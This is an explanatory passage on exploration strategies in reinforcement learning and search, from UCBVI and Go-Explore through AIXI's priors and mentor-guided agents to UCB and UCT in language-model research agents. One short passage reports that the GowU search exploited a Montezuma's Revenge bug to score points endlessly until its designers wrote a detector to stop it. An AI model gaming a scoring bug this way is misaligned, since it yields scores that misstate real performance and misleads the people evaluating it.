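In GP-UCB and MaxSearch, each trial starts from the same situation. When actions change the situation, an agent may need to take many correct actions before it reaches anything unfamiliar.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with 20 doors. Each door has two buttons, one that opens it and one that ends the episode, and the only reward is behind the last door. An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the reward in one episode out of 2²⁰, or about one in a million. ε-greedy is no better before the first success, because every button it has tried has given zero reward. An agent that remembers which buttons opened doors, and always goes to the first door where it isn't sure which button to press, needs at most 21 episodes to reach the reward.

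To do this, the agent has to plan its exploration. It needs a reason to press 12 familiar buttons before it can try an unfamiliar one at door 13. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, provides one by treating any action that the agent hasn't tried often enough in a given state as if it led to the maximum reward. The agent then plans as usual, which leads it towards the nearest of these actions.

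UCRL2 (2010) keeps confidence intervals around all the rewards and transition probabilities. As *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) explains, UCRL2 then looks for the best policy in the most optimistic model that is still statistically plausible. Its regret bound grows in proportion to the diameter, the average time the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. If some mistake can't be undone, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

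UCBVI, from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, is simpler. It estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and works backwards from the last step of an episode, rating each action by

Q(s, a) = min{H, R(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) + b(s, a)}.

H is the number of steps in an episode, R is the reward, P̂ is the estimated transition probabilities, and V(s′) is the rating of the best action in the next state. The simplest bonus b is 7HL/√N(s, a), where N is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and L is a logarithmic term. An untried action gets the maximum rating of H. Because V includes the bonuses of later states, an untried button at door 13 also raises the rating of the right button at door 1.

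A refined version makes the bonus smaller where the value of the next state varies little. With S states, A actions and K episodes, its regret is at most

30HL√(SAK) + 2500H²S²AL² + 4H^(3/2)√(KL),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L = ln(5H²SAK/δ). The first term dominates in the long run and matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The second is a large one-off cost of learning how the environment works. For the corridor, this cost is so large that the bound doesn't rule out missing the reward every time until after a trillion episodes. But doubling the corridor's length multiplies the second term by less than 20, while random action needs a million times as many episodes.

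*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) finally removed the logarithmic factors. Its algorithm achieves an average regret proportional to √(H³SAK) once K is large enough, which is the best possible rate when the transition probabilities can differ at every step of an episode. The logarithm in the main bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. The agent's ratings can then fall below the true values, and most of the proof is devoted to limiting the regret this adds.

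### Unfamiliar screens in *Montezuma's Revenge*

These methods rely on counting visits to each state. In a video game, the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so almost every count is zero. Designers therefore looked for a measure of how familiar a screen is. The standard test became *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must cross rooms full of traps and collect keys, and rewards are far apart.

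Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts in 2016. The agent trains a model that assigns a probability to every screen, and measures how much a screen's probability rises after the model sees it once more. If the probability rises from p to p′, the pseudo-count is p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p). For example, a rise from 0.010 to 0.011 corresponds to about 10 visits. Visits to one screen also raise the pseudo-counts of similar screens.

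Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose random weights are fixed. The prediction error shrinks for screens like those the agent has already seen, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. The agent gets this error as an extra reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports that RND scored 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. RND can still mistake random noise for novelty, as in the example of the endlessly interesting coin.

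Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and colleagues, keeps an archive of saved game states, grouped by a coarse version of the screen. It returns to a saved state, explores from there and saves anything new. Afterwards it trains a policy to reproduce the best runs reliably. It scored 43,791 without using game-specific knowledge, but it needed a hand-designed way to group similar screens, and it explored a deterministic version of the game.

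### Exploring without training a policy

An agent that trains on novelty bonuses is chasing a moving target, because each bonus fades as the agent learns to reach it. Mhammedi and Cohan avoid training during exploration altogether. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs 128 copies of an Atari game in four groups:

- Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for a short stretch, usually 5 to 15 steps in *Montezuma's Revenge*.
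- The winner is the surviving copy with the highest score. RND's prediction error breaks ties in favour of the least familiar screen.
- Any copy that has lost a life restarts from the winner's saved state. If a whole group dies, its copies go back to earlier states.
- After 10 to 20 rounds, every copy in the group moves to the winner's state. A group with a lower score than the overall winner moves there too.

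Copying helps in the corridor because the group needs only one correct press at each door, whereas a single random agent must press correctly 20 times in a row. If ten copies start at the first door and copies of the survivors replace the failures after each press, the chance that all ten fail at a given door is 1 in 1,024. The chance that the group fails somewhere along 20 doors is therefore about 2%, and the whole attempt takes 200 button presses. This works because a wrong button ends the episode at once. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that for any fixed search strategy, there are trees on which it takes exponentially long.

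GowU only finds good runs, so a second phase trains a policy to play the game. It starts near the end of a successful run and moves the starting point back as the policy improves. The average scores were:

| Game | GowU, exploration | GowU, final policy | Go-Explore | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 |
| *Pitfall!* | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,945 | −3 |
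| *Venture* | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 |

BYOL-Hindsight, a more recent method based on novelty bonuses, scored roughly 14,500, 16,200 and 2,300. GowU explored each game 100 times, using 400 million frames per run for *Montezuma's Revenge* and up to 600 million for the others. Unlike Go-Explore, it explored while the game randomly repeated the previous action 25% of the time. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose winners at random instead of by unfamiliarity, the search never completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

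GowU was also tested on simulated robots. A robot hand had to use a hammer, open a door and move a ball, and a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. GowU found a solution in every run, after an average of 27,000 frames for the hammer and 10 million for the maze. The final policies used only images as input and succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

Mhammedi and Cohan claim that their method explores ten times as efficiently as methods based on novelty bonuses, but this figure excludes the second phase, in which the final policy is trained. Each final Atari policy learned from ten exploration runs, which took 4 billion frames in total for *Montezuma's Revenge*, and training it took another 15 to 20 billion frames.

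The designers also gave the method help that the scores don't show. They gave the robot hand an extra reward for first touching the right object, and switched off the time limit in *Pitfall!* during exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the search found a bug that let it collect points forever in one room, so they wrote a detector that treats any copy using the bug as dead. GowU ranks copies by score, so it could not have detected the problem itself.

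Above all, GowU has to be able to save and restore any state, which is seldom practical outside a simulator.

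## What can exploration guarantee when some mistakes are permanent?

Suppose the chemist's reactor has two unmarked valves, and the program has to open one of them at each step. One valve lets in solvent, and the reactor makes one unit of product. The other lets in air, which permanently ruins the reactor. If the program opens the left valve first with probability p, its expected regret over n steps is at least pn if the left valve is the bad one and (1 − p)n if the right one is. At least one of these is n/2 or more. No rule can avoid this, because the program can only tell the valves apart by opening one.

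*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a problem of this form to show that no algorithm can have low regret in every environment with traps, meaning states that cause a permanent loss of reward. UCRL2's guarantee excludes traps by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. UCBVI's guarantee assumes that each episode starts afresh, so a ruined reactor reduces reward for one episode at most.

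Kosoy points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy program that has already found the good valve still opens the bad one on 5% of its steps, so the reactor has a 0.6% chance of surviving the next 100 steps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that Thompson sampling's average regret goes to zero in a very broad class of environments, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

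### An agent that considers every computable world

The program could do better if it knew something about valves beforehand. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with the broadest possible prior. It considers every environment ν that a computer could simulate and gives each a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. If one environment needs a program 10 bits longer than another's, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI follows the policy π with the highest value of

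Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over all ν,

where V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of π in ν. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every result. If the world is computable, the truth is always among AIXI's hypotheses, so it couldn't make the robot Adam's mistake of having no way to represent the right answer. But nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate its choices exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also stresses that AIXI is optimal only on average under its prior, and other agents may do better in a particular environment.

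AIXI needs no exploration bonus because it experiments whenever it expects to gain more reward than it gives up. The same calculation may lead it to stop experimenting for good. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to the second action always giving 0 and ¼ to it giving 1 from the start, and it spreads the remaining ¼ over the possibilities that it switches to 1 at a later step. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

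On a scale where 1 means getting the maximum reward at every step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than 0.50, so the agent gives up on the second action, even if it would have given a reward on the next step.

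### A belief that the agent never tests

How soon AIXI stops exploring depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen prior can prevent AIXI from exploring at all.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as always using catalyst C, the worst of the three. They construct an environment that matches the original prior's predictions while the agent follows this policy, but pays 0 forever once it deviates. They then mix this environment with the original prior in the ratio 1 to ε. As long as the agent uses C, both parts of the mixture predict the same results, so no result can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that trying A or B would end all its rewards, so it values trying them at less than 0.01. C succeeds 30% of the time, so AIXI keeps using it and learns C's success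 rate accurately, but learns nothing about A or B.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still counts as universal, because it gives some weight to every computable environment. A programming language in which the punishing environment has a very short program produces this prior. Changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors for an agent that only predicts, but Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

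They consider the languages behind such priors unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural language. One could require that programs written for an ordinary language need few extra bits to run in the new one, but the languages behind these priors can meet that requirement. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits.

The result has exceptions. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead ignores later punishments. Designers can also add exploration that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling for this. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds ε-greedy exploration to Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions. The paper proves that the resulting agent's performance eventually gets close to optimal, with a remaining gap that depends on the exploration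 rate.

### What an approximation of AIXI learned to play

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced both parts of AIXI, prediction and planning, with methods that run on an ordinary workstation. Their agent predicts the next bit of its experience by averaging over a large set of models, with more weight on simpler ones. Each model uses only recent bits (at most 32 to 96, depending on the game). The agent plans with ρUCT, a version of UCT in which each node stands for a whole history of actions and results instead of a state. It generates trial runs from its own learned model, so it doesn't need a simulator.

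The agent was tested on nine small games without being told the rules. With enough experience and search, it played eight of them almost perfectly, including tic-tac-toe against a random opponent and Kuhn poker, a three-card game that took it 5 million steps to learn.

Another of the eight problems requires the agent to experiment. It must choose between two doors, gaining 10 points if it finds gold and losing 100 if it finds a tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the more promising door loses 6.5 points on average, but after two results that agree it gains 6.7. In a harder version, listening works only while the agent is sitting down, and it must stand up before it can open a door. The agent averaged 3.97 points per step in this version with ρUCT, and −0.97 with a planner that ran the same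 number of simulations without building a tree.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

In principle, ρUCT can choose an experiment for what the agent will learn from it, but only if the benefit arrives within its planning horizon, which was between 2 and 12 steps. Veness and colleagues therefore also had the agent take random actions. In Pacman, almost every action was random at first, and 61% still were after 50,000 steps. This did no lasting harm because the game restarts when a ghost catches the agent. Their argument that the agent approaches the best long-run average reward is likewise limited to ergodic environments, where the agent can always recover from a mistake.

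### Exploring enough to be optimal everywhere

Low regret is impossible when there are traps, so theorists have looked for weaker goals. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two. Let V*(t) be the highest expected future reward available from the agent's position at step t, and V(t) the expected future reward from following its own policy from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(t) − V(t) goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of a given class, such as all the computable ones. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Both definitions compare policies only from the agent's current position, so a program that has ruined the reactor counts as optimal, because no policy can earn any reward from then on.

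Even strong asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve. Suppose an agent takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t, but an important opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the agent may well never discover the opportunity. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves this goal in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted. Inq considers experiments of every length and is more likely to pursue those it expects to yield more information.

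Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that such exploration has a drawback. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Under these assumptions, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least a fixed positive probability.

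If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person who could never again get near anything dangerous could do very little. They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for weak optimality.

The proof first shows that the agent must never stop trying any plan. Suppose it stops trying one after 50 attempts, although it still has opportunities. Another computable environment would have produced the same results so far, but there the 51st attempt leads to maximal reward forever. The agent would also stop after 50 attempts in that environment and miss the reward, so it wouldn't be optimal in every computable environment. It therefore has to make the 51st attempt and, by the same argument, every later one. This step relies on the assumption about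 near-maximal rewards, because an agent that already had them would miss nothing by stopping. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and approaches zero as the attempts continue.

One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He never tested the idea, even though this meant he could never rule it out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and if it survived, it would have to keep jumping.

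The theorem gives no timescale for destruction, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. The result also depends heavily on requiring optimality in every computable environment. A designer who excludes worlds where jumping off a roof leads to paradise can build an agent that never jumps, though the agent will miss out if the excluded world is real. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues say that giving up exploration, as AIXI may do, seems reasonable given their result.

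### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. They prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. The proof requires that Mentee's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted.

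One experiment tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap got a reward of −30 at every step afterwards. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got a higher average reward than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, while handing control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The three other agents explored until they fell into traps. They had no access to the mentor's knowledge, so the experiment shows how valuable that knowledge was more than how well Mentee used it.

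Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the mentor would do no better from inside the trap.

Kosoy's method gives a stronger guarantee in a narrower setting. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment with finitely many states and how an advisor would behave in it. The advisor never enters a trap and has some chance of taking the best action. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose. With the two valves, the agent needs to watch the advisor only once. Kosoy's bound covers regret from the first step, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap. If the agent looks 16 times further ahead, the bound on its regret grows only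 8-fold and the number of times it needs the advisor roughly doubles.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends guarantees of this kind to environments with infinitely many states, using an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline risky choices. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves limits on what such caution can achieve and gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when its inputs come from a fixed distribution.

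### Exploring outwards from a safe start

If dangerous settings give some warning, an agent can explore without help. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, adds a lower confidence bound to GP-UCB's upper one and uses it to decide which points the agent may try at all. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out what it needs:

- a threshold h that the measured value f(x) must never fall below
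- at least one setting that the designer already knows to be safe
- confidence bounds that hold with high probability
- in the original version, a limit L on how fast f can change.

If l(x) is the lower confidence bound at a safe point x, then another point x′ is also safe if

l(x) − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Suppose a yield below 30% means tar is forming and will ruin the reactor. The chemist knows that 50 degrees is safe, and that the yield changes by at most 2 percentage points per degree. If a trial at 50 degrees gives a lower bound of 65% on the yield, the yield must be at least 30% within 17.5 degrees in either direction. The program can then try 67 degrees. If the lower bound there is 50%, everything up to 77 degrees is safe.

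SafeOpt considers safe points that might have the highest yield or might enlarge the safe region, and tries the one whose value is most uncertain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified version to tune the controller of a flying robot, which a bad setting could crash. This version drops the Lipschitz constant L and calls a setting safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound is above the threshold. Safety then depends on whether the designer chose a kernel that suits the function.

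This caution can keep SafeOpt from finding the best setting. Suppose the yield dips below 30% between 80 and 85 degrees, then climbs to 90% at 120. SafeOpt can't cross the dip, so it will never find the better temperature, however many trials it runs. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that SafeOpt aims only for the best point it can reach from its starting set, and misses an optimum in a separate safe region. A designer could add a starting point on the far side, but she would already have to know it was safe.

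SafeOpt also can't find the temperature w at which a catalyst suddenly breaks down. The jump at w exceeds any limit on how fast the function changes, and trials below w don't show that it is near. Bisection locates w in 7 trials, but the catalyst breaks down in about half of them.

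## How are UCB and UCT used by language-model agents that run experiments?

GP-UCB and SafeOpt choose among settings that a designer can describe in advance, such as a range of temperatures. A language-model agent can generate new hypotheses or new versions of a program, so nobody has to specify the options beforehand. The agent still has to decide which earlier result to build on, and several systems use UCB or UCT for this.

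### A tree of hypotheses

The user of AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, supplies a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, have it search a tree in which every node is a hypothesis about the data. One example is that neighbouring river basins in South America have similar rates of fish evolution. In each round, the system does the following:

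- It follows the UCT rule, with progressive widening, down the tree to a hypothesis to build on.
- It shows a language model the hypotheses and results on that branch, and asks for a new experiment and a hypothesis about the outcome.
- The model writes code to test the hypothesis on the data, with up to six attempts to make it work.
- The system calculates a reward and adds it to the record of every node on the path.

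AutoDiscovery tests each hypothesis directly, so it doesn't need random trial runs to estimate the hypothesis's value. Each hypothesis takes about 75 seconds on average.

The reward depends on how much the test changes the model's answers. AutoDiscovery asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, runs the test, then shows the model the results and asks another 30 times. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the test and 3 times after it. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the first set of answers gives a prior of Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78. Adding the second set gives a posterior of Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. Because the mean has crossed 0.5, the result counts as surprising and the reward is 1; otherwise it would be 0.

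This rule has some odd consequences:

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 16 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0 |

A model gets the full reward for changing three of its 30 answers if they were almost evenly split, but no reward for going from a majority to unanimity on the same answer.

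AutoDiscovery combines the two sets of answers itself because the model is bad at weighing new evidence against its earlier beliefs. In one test, GPT-4o's answers put the probability that health strongly predicts lifespan at 96%. After Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the figure fell to 51%, about what those facts alone would suggest. Combining the answers from before and after gives 74%.

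### Surprising to whom?

Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields including biology and economics, with 500 experiments on each. The number of surprising discoveries was 5–29% higher than with other search methods, and AutoDiscovery did best on 17 of the datasets. The other methods included independent proposals, a single long chain of experiments, and a greedy tree search that used the same rule without the exploration bonus.

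All the methods had the same reward, so this is a fair comparison of search rules. But GPT-4o's surprise was both the reward and the measure of success, and a result can surprise GPT-4o without being new to science or even true. Most of the surprises came from hypotheses that GPT-4o had rated as likely but the test didn't support. A dataset too small to reveal a real effect, or a mistake in the code, could produce the same result. Two annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged that the code faithfully implemented about 98% of them. If the other 2% is typical, about ten of every 500 experiments are faulty, and faulty experiments may be more common among the surprises.

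The team also asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject to rate more than 500 hypotheses. They compared AutoDiscovery's reward with three simpler ones, which asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful:

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Average interest | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
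| Model calls it surprising | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the model's change of belief therefore works much better than asking the model whether it is surprised. (The 67% can't be a simple average over the raters, because the figures for people with low, medium and high familiarity with the data were all between 62% and 66%.) But people found these hypotheses no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues think interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. It may also be that surprise alone isn't a good guide to which findings matter.

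### Making the tree deeper

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues changed both the reward and the search. The reward grows with the change in the mean, so it would be about seven times as large for the first row of the earlier table as for the third. The model can also answer "maybe" or decline to comment.

Agarwal and colleagues dropped progressive widening because it produced wide, shallow trees with fairly simple hypotheses. Their new rule, recursive UCB1, compares a node's own UCT score with those of its children. If the node has the highest score, it gets a new child. Otherwise, the search moves to the highest-scoring child and repeats the comparison there. Suppose a node has had 10 visits, its parent 30 and its child 2. With UCT's usual formula, the node's bonus is 0.82 and the child's is 1.52, so the search moves to the child unless its results have been much worse. They report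 deeper trees and more complex hypotheses, but describe this as an observation from their runs and give no measurements.

*LLMZero* (2026) uses UCT to choose which training run of a language model to extend. To decide when to add a branch, it has an imaginary new child compete with the existing children at each node. It assumes that the new child will score as well as its parent and counts it as having had an equal share of the parent's visits. If the parent has had 12 visits and has three children, the visits are split four ways and the new child counts as having had three.

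### Ranking programs instead of averaging results

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) searches for computer programs. The user supplies a task that a computer can score, such as forecasting hospital admissions, and a language model rewrites earlier programs to improve the score. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, choose which program to rewrite with a rule based on PUCT. It picks the program u with the highest value of

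rank(u) + c · (1/|T|) · √N / (1 + V(u)).

Here rank(u) runs from 0 for the worst program so far to 1 for the best, and |T| is the number of programs. V(u) is 1 plus the number of programs descended from u, and N is the sum of V over all programs. Aygün and colleagues found that c = 1 works well.

Ranks are used because a program's score may have no known upper limit, but with ranks a large improvement counts no more than a slight one that reaches the same rank. Every program has the same prior, 1/|T|, so the search doesn't use the model's guess about which program is most promising.

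ERA's search also considers every program in the tree at once instead of working down from the root, and rates each one by its own score. In the chain example from the section on UCT, UCT had to find the best reward many times before the averages near the root reflected it. In ERA, a good program deep in the tree can be chosen for rewriting immediately. Aygün and colleagues say this makes the method closer to a UCB rule applied to a flat list than to the tree search in AlphaZero.

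Suppose there are 100 programs and V averages 10, so N is 1,000. If the best program has V = 40, its score is 1.01. A program that the search has never built on gets a bonus of 0.16, so the search will choose it over the best program if it ranks in about the top 15%. With 1,000 programs and the same average V, the bonus falls to 0.05, and such a program must rank in about the top 5% to be chosen. Unlike UCB1, ERA may therefore never return to a program that scored badly on its only test.

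ERA has nevertheless produced good software. It implemented 87 methods for combining gene-activity data from different laboratories while removing technical differences between them, and 40 of these beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best one improved on the top published score by 14%, partly by combining two existing methods. In forecasting US COVID-19 hospital admissions, ERA's main model had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. However, ERA was tested retrospectively and didn't have to make its forecasts during the season. Another 14 strategies beat the ensemble in a shorter test covering three forecast dates.

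Much of this success depended on ideas in the prompt. For the gene-activity task, Aygün and colleagues gave the model summaries of published methods and asked it to combine them in pairs. Of the 55 combinations, 24 outperformed both of their parent methods.

### Is the search rule or the proposer the limit?

Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with simply taking the best of many independent attempts by the same model. The results for the gene-activity task and a flu-forecasting task were:

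| Model | Gene activity (higher is better): independent | ERA | Flu error (lower is better): independent | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. In seven, its lead was larger than the typical variation between runs, which is about 0.01 for gene activity and 1 for flu. GPT-5 varies more than this. But the choice of model mattered at least as much. On flu, independent attempts by GPT-5 beat ERA running on three of the other models.

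The table shows the benefit of building on earlier programs, but not whether the exploration bonus helps, because a greedy search builds on earlier programs too. Agarwal and colleagues tested the bonus more directly by comparing AutoDiscovery with a greedy search that differed only in lacking the bonus. The bonus helped with GPT-4o, but the two searches did equally well with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at greater length. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so it has less need for a search rule that prevents repetition. They also expect greedy search to fall behind in runs of more than 500 experiments.

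AI Scientist-v2, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes papers about it, uses a language model instead of a UCB bonus to choose promising experiments. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see how much it matters. Within each stage, the system grows a tree of experiments. With a set probability, it picks one that crashed or produced a faulty plot and tries to fix it. Otherwise, the language model picks the most promising experiment based on its scores, how its training went and the quality of its plots. At the end of the stage, the model chooses one experiment as the starting point for the next. This lets the system use evidence that a single score leaves out, but nothing guarantees that it will return to a neglected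 branch.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's search policy from its operators, the ways it can turn old solutions into new ones. The researchers combined greedy search, MCTS and evolutionary search, which modifies a population of solutions, with different sets of operators. They tested these combinations on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and found that good performance depends critically on how the policy and the operators work together. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that, in this study, the more advanced policies brought only marginal benefits with the operators of AIDE, an earlier agent.

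*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) later compared agents while controlling more of the other differences between them. It gave six agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run on 18 research tasks. AI Scientist-v2 had the highest average improvement, 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst possible result to the best. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, got 0.192. AIRA, a UCT agent from Toledo and colleagues' study, came last.

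Zou and colleagues found that greedy search did well when small changes often improved the result, while broader search was more useful when improvements were rare. They then built an agent that starts greedily and explores several branches when progress stops. It beat the other six agents, but they designed it after analysing those agents' results and treat its success as preliminary support for their explanation.

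Changing the model can greatly change an agent's results even if the search stays the same. *MARS* (2026) tested AIRA on MLE-bench tasks, where AIRA won medals in 20.0% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

UCT's small effect in these studies is unsurprising. Even with three catalysts, UCB1's regret guarantee became useful only after thousands of trials, whereas these agents run at most a few hundred experiments and sometimes only a dozen. An exploration bonus also can't make an agent test a good idea that the model never suggests.

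### A poor idea or a poor test of it?

When the chemist gets a bad yield, the cause is usually either the catalyst or bad luck, and more trials will show which. A research idea can also score badly because of a poor implementation. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that UCT and other score-based rules confuse bad ideas with badly implemented ones. For example, an untuned Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may score below a carefully tuned older design. A search guided by scores will then keep refining the older design, although the Transformer might be better after the same amount of tuning.

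An exploration bonus only partly solves this problem. It can send the search back to an idea with few trials, but it treats a low score from a crash the same as one from a bad idea. It also gives the agent no information about what to fix.

Agentic Reasoning for Tree Search (ARTS) replaces the UCB rule with a language model's judgement. Before the search begins, one model, called the scientist, must study the data and the scoring method without changing anything. It then examines the code and logs of earlier experiments, decides which one to build on, and lists several hypotheses with a probability for each. A separate program draws one hypothesis at random, because the scientist tends to pick the first on its own list. A second model, the executor, writes and runs the code.

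In one task, the agents had to classify harmful patterns of brain activity, and lower scores were better. ARTS began with an image-recognition network that scored 0.557. Two variations on it scored worse, at 0.702 and 0.565, but the logs showed that both were still improving when training stopped, so ARTS kept the approach and eventually reached 0.467. AIRA began with a similar network and a better score, 0.513. It then switched to other approaches, where later experiments scored 4.08 and 9.43, and never returned to its first one.

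Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS with AIRA and two other methods on 22 tasks, running each method three times for eight hours. ARTS was best or tied for best on 16 tasks, and its average score, scaled by the gap between the baseline and the best human result, was 15.3% higher than that of the best of the other methods. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 0.551 to 0.549 on a task with a standard error of about 0.02. Each run was also scored by its best result on validation data, which tends to inflate the scores of all the methods. Zou and colleagues avoided this by scoring each agent's chosen solution on separate test data.

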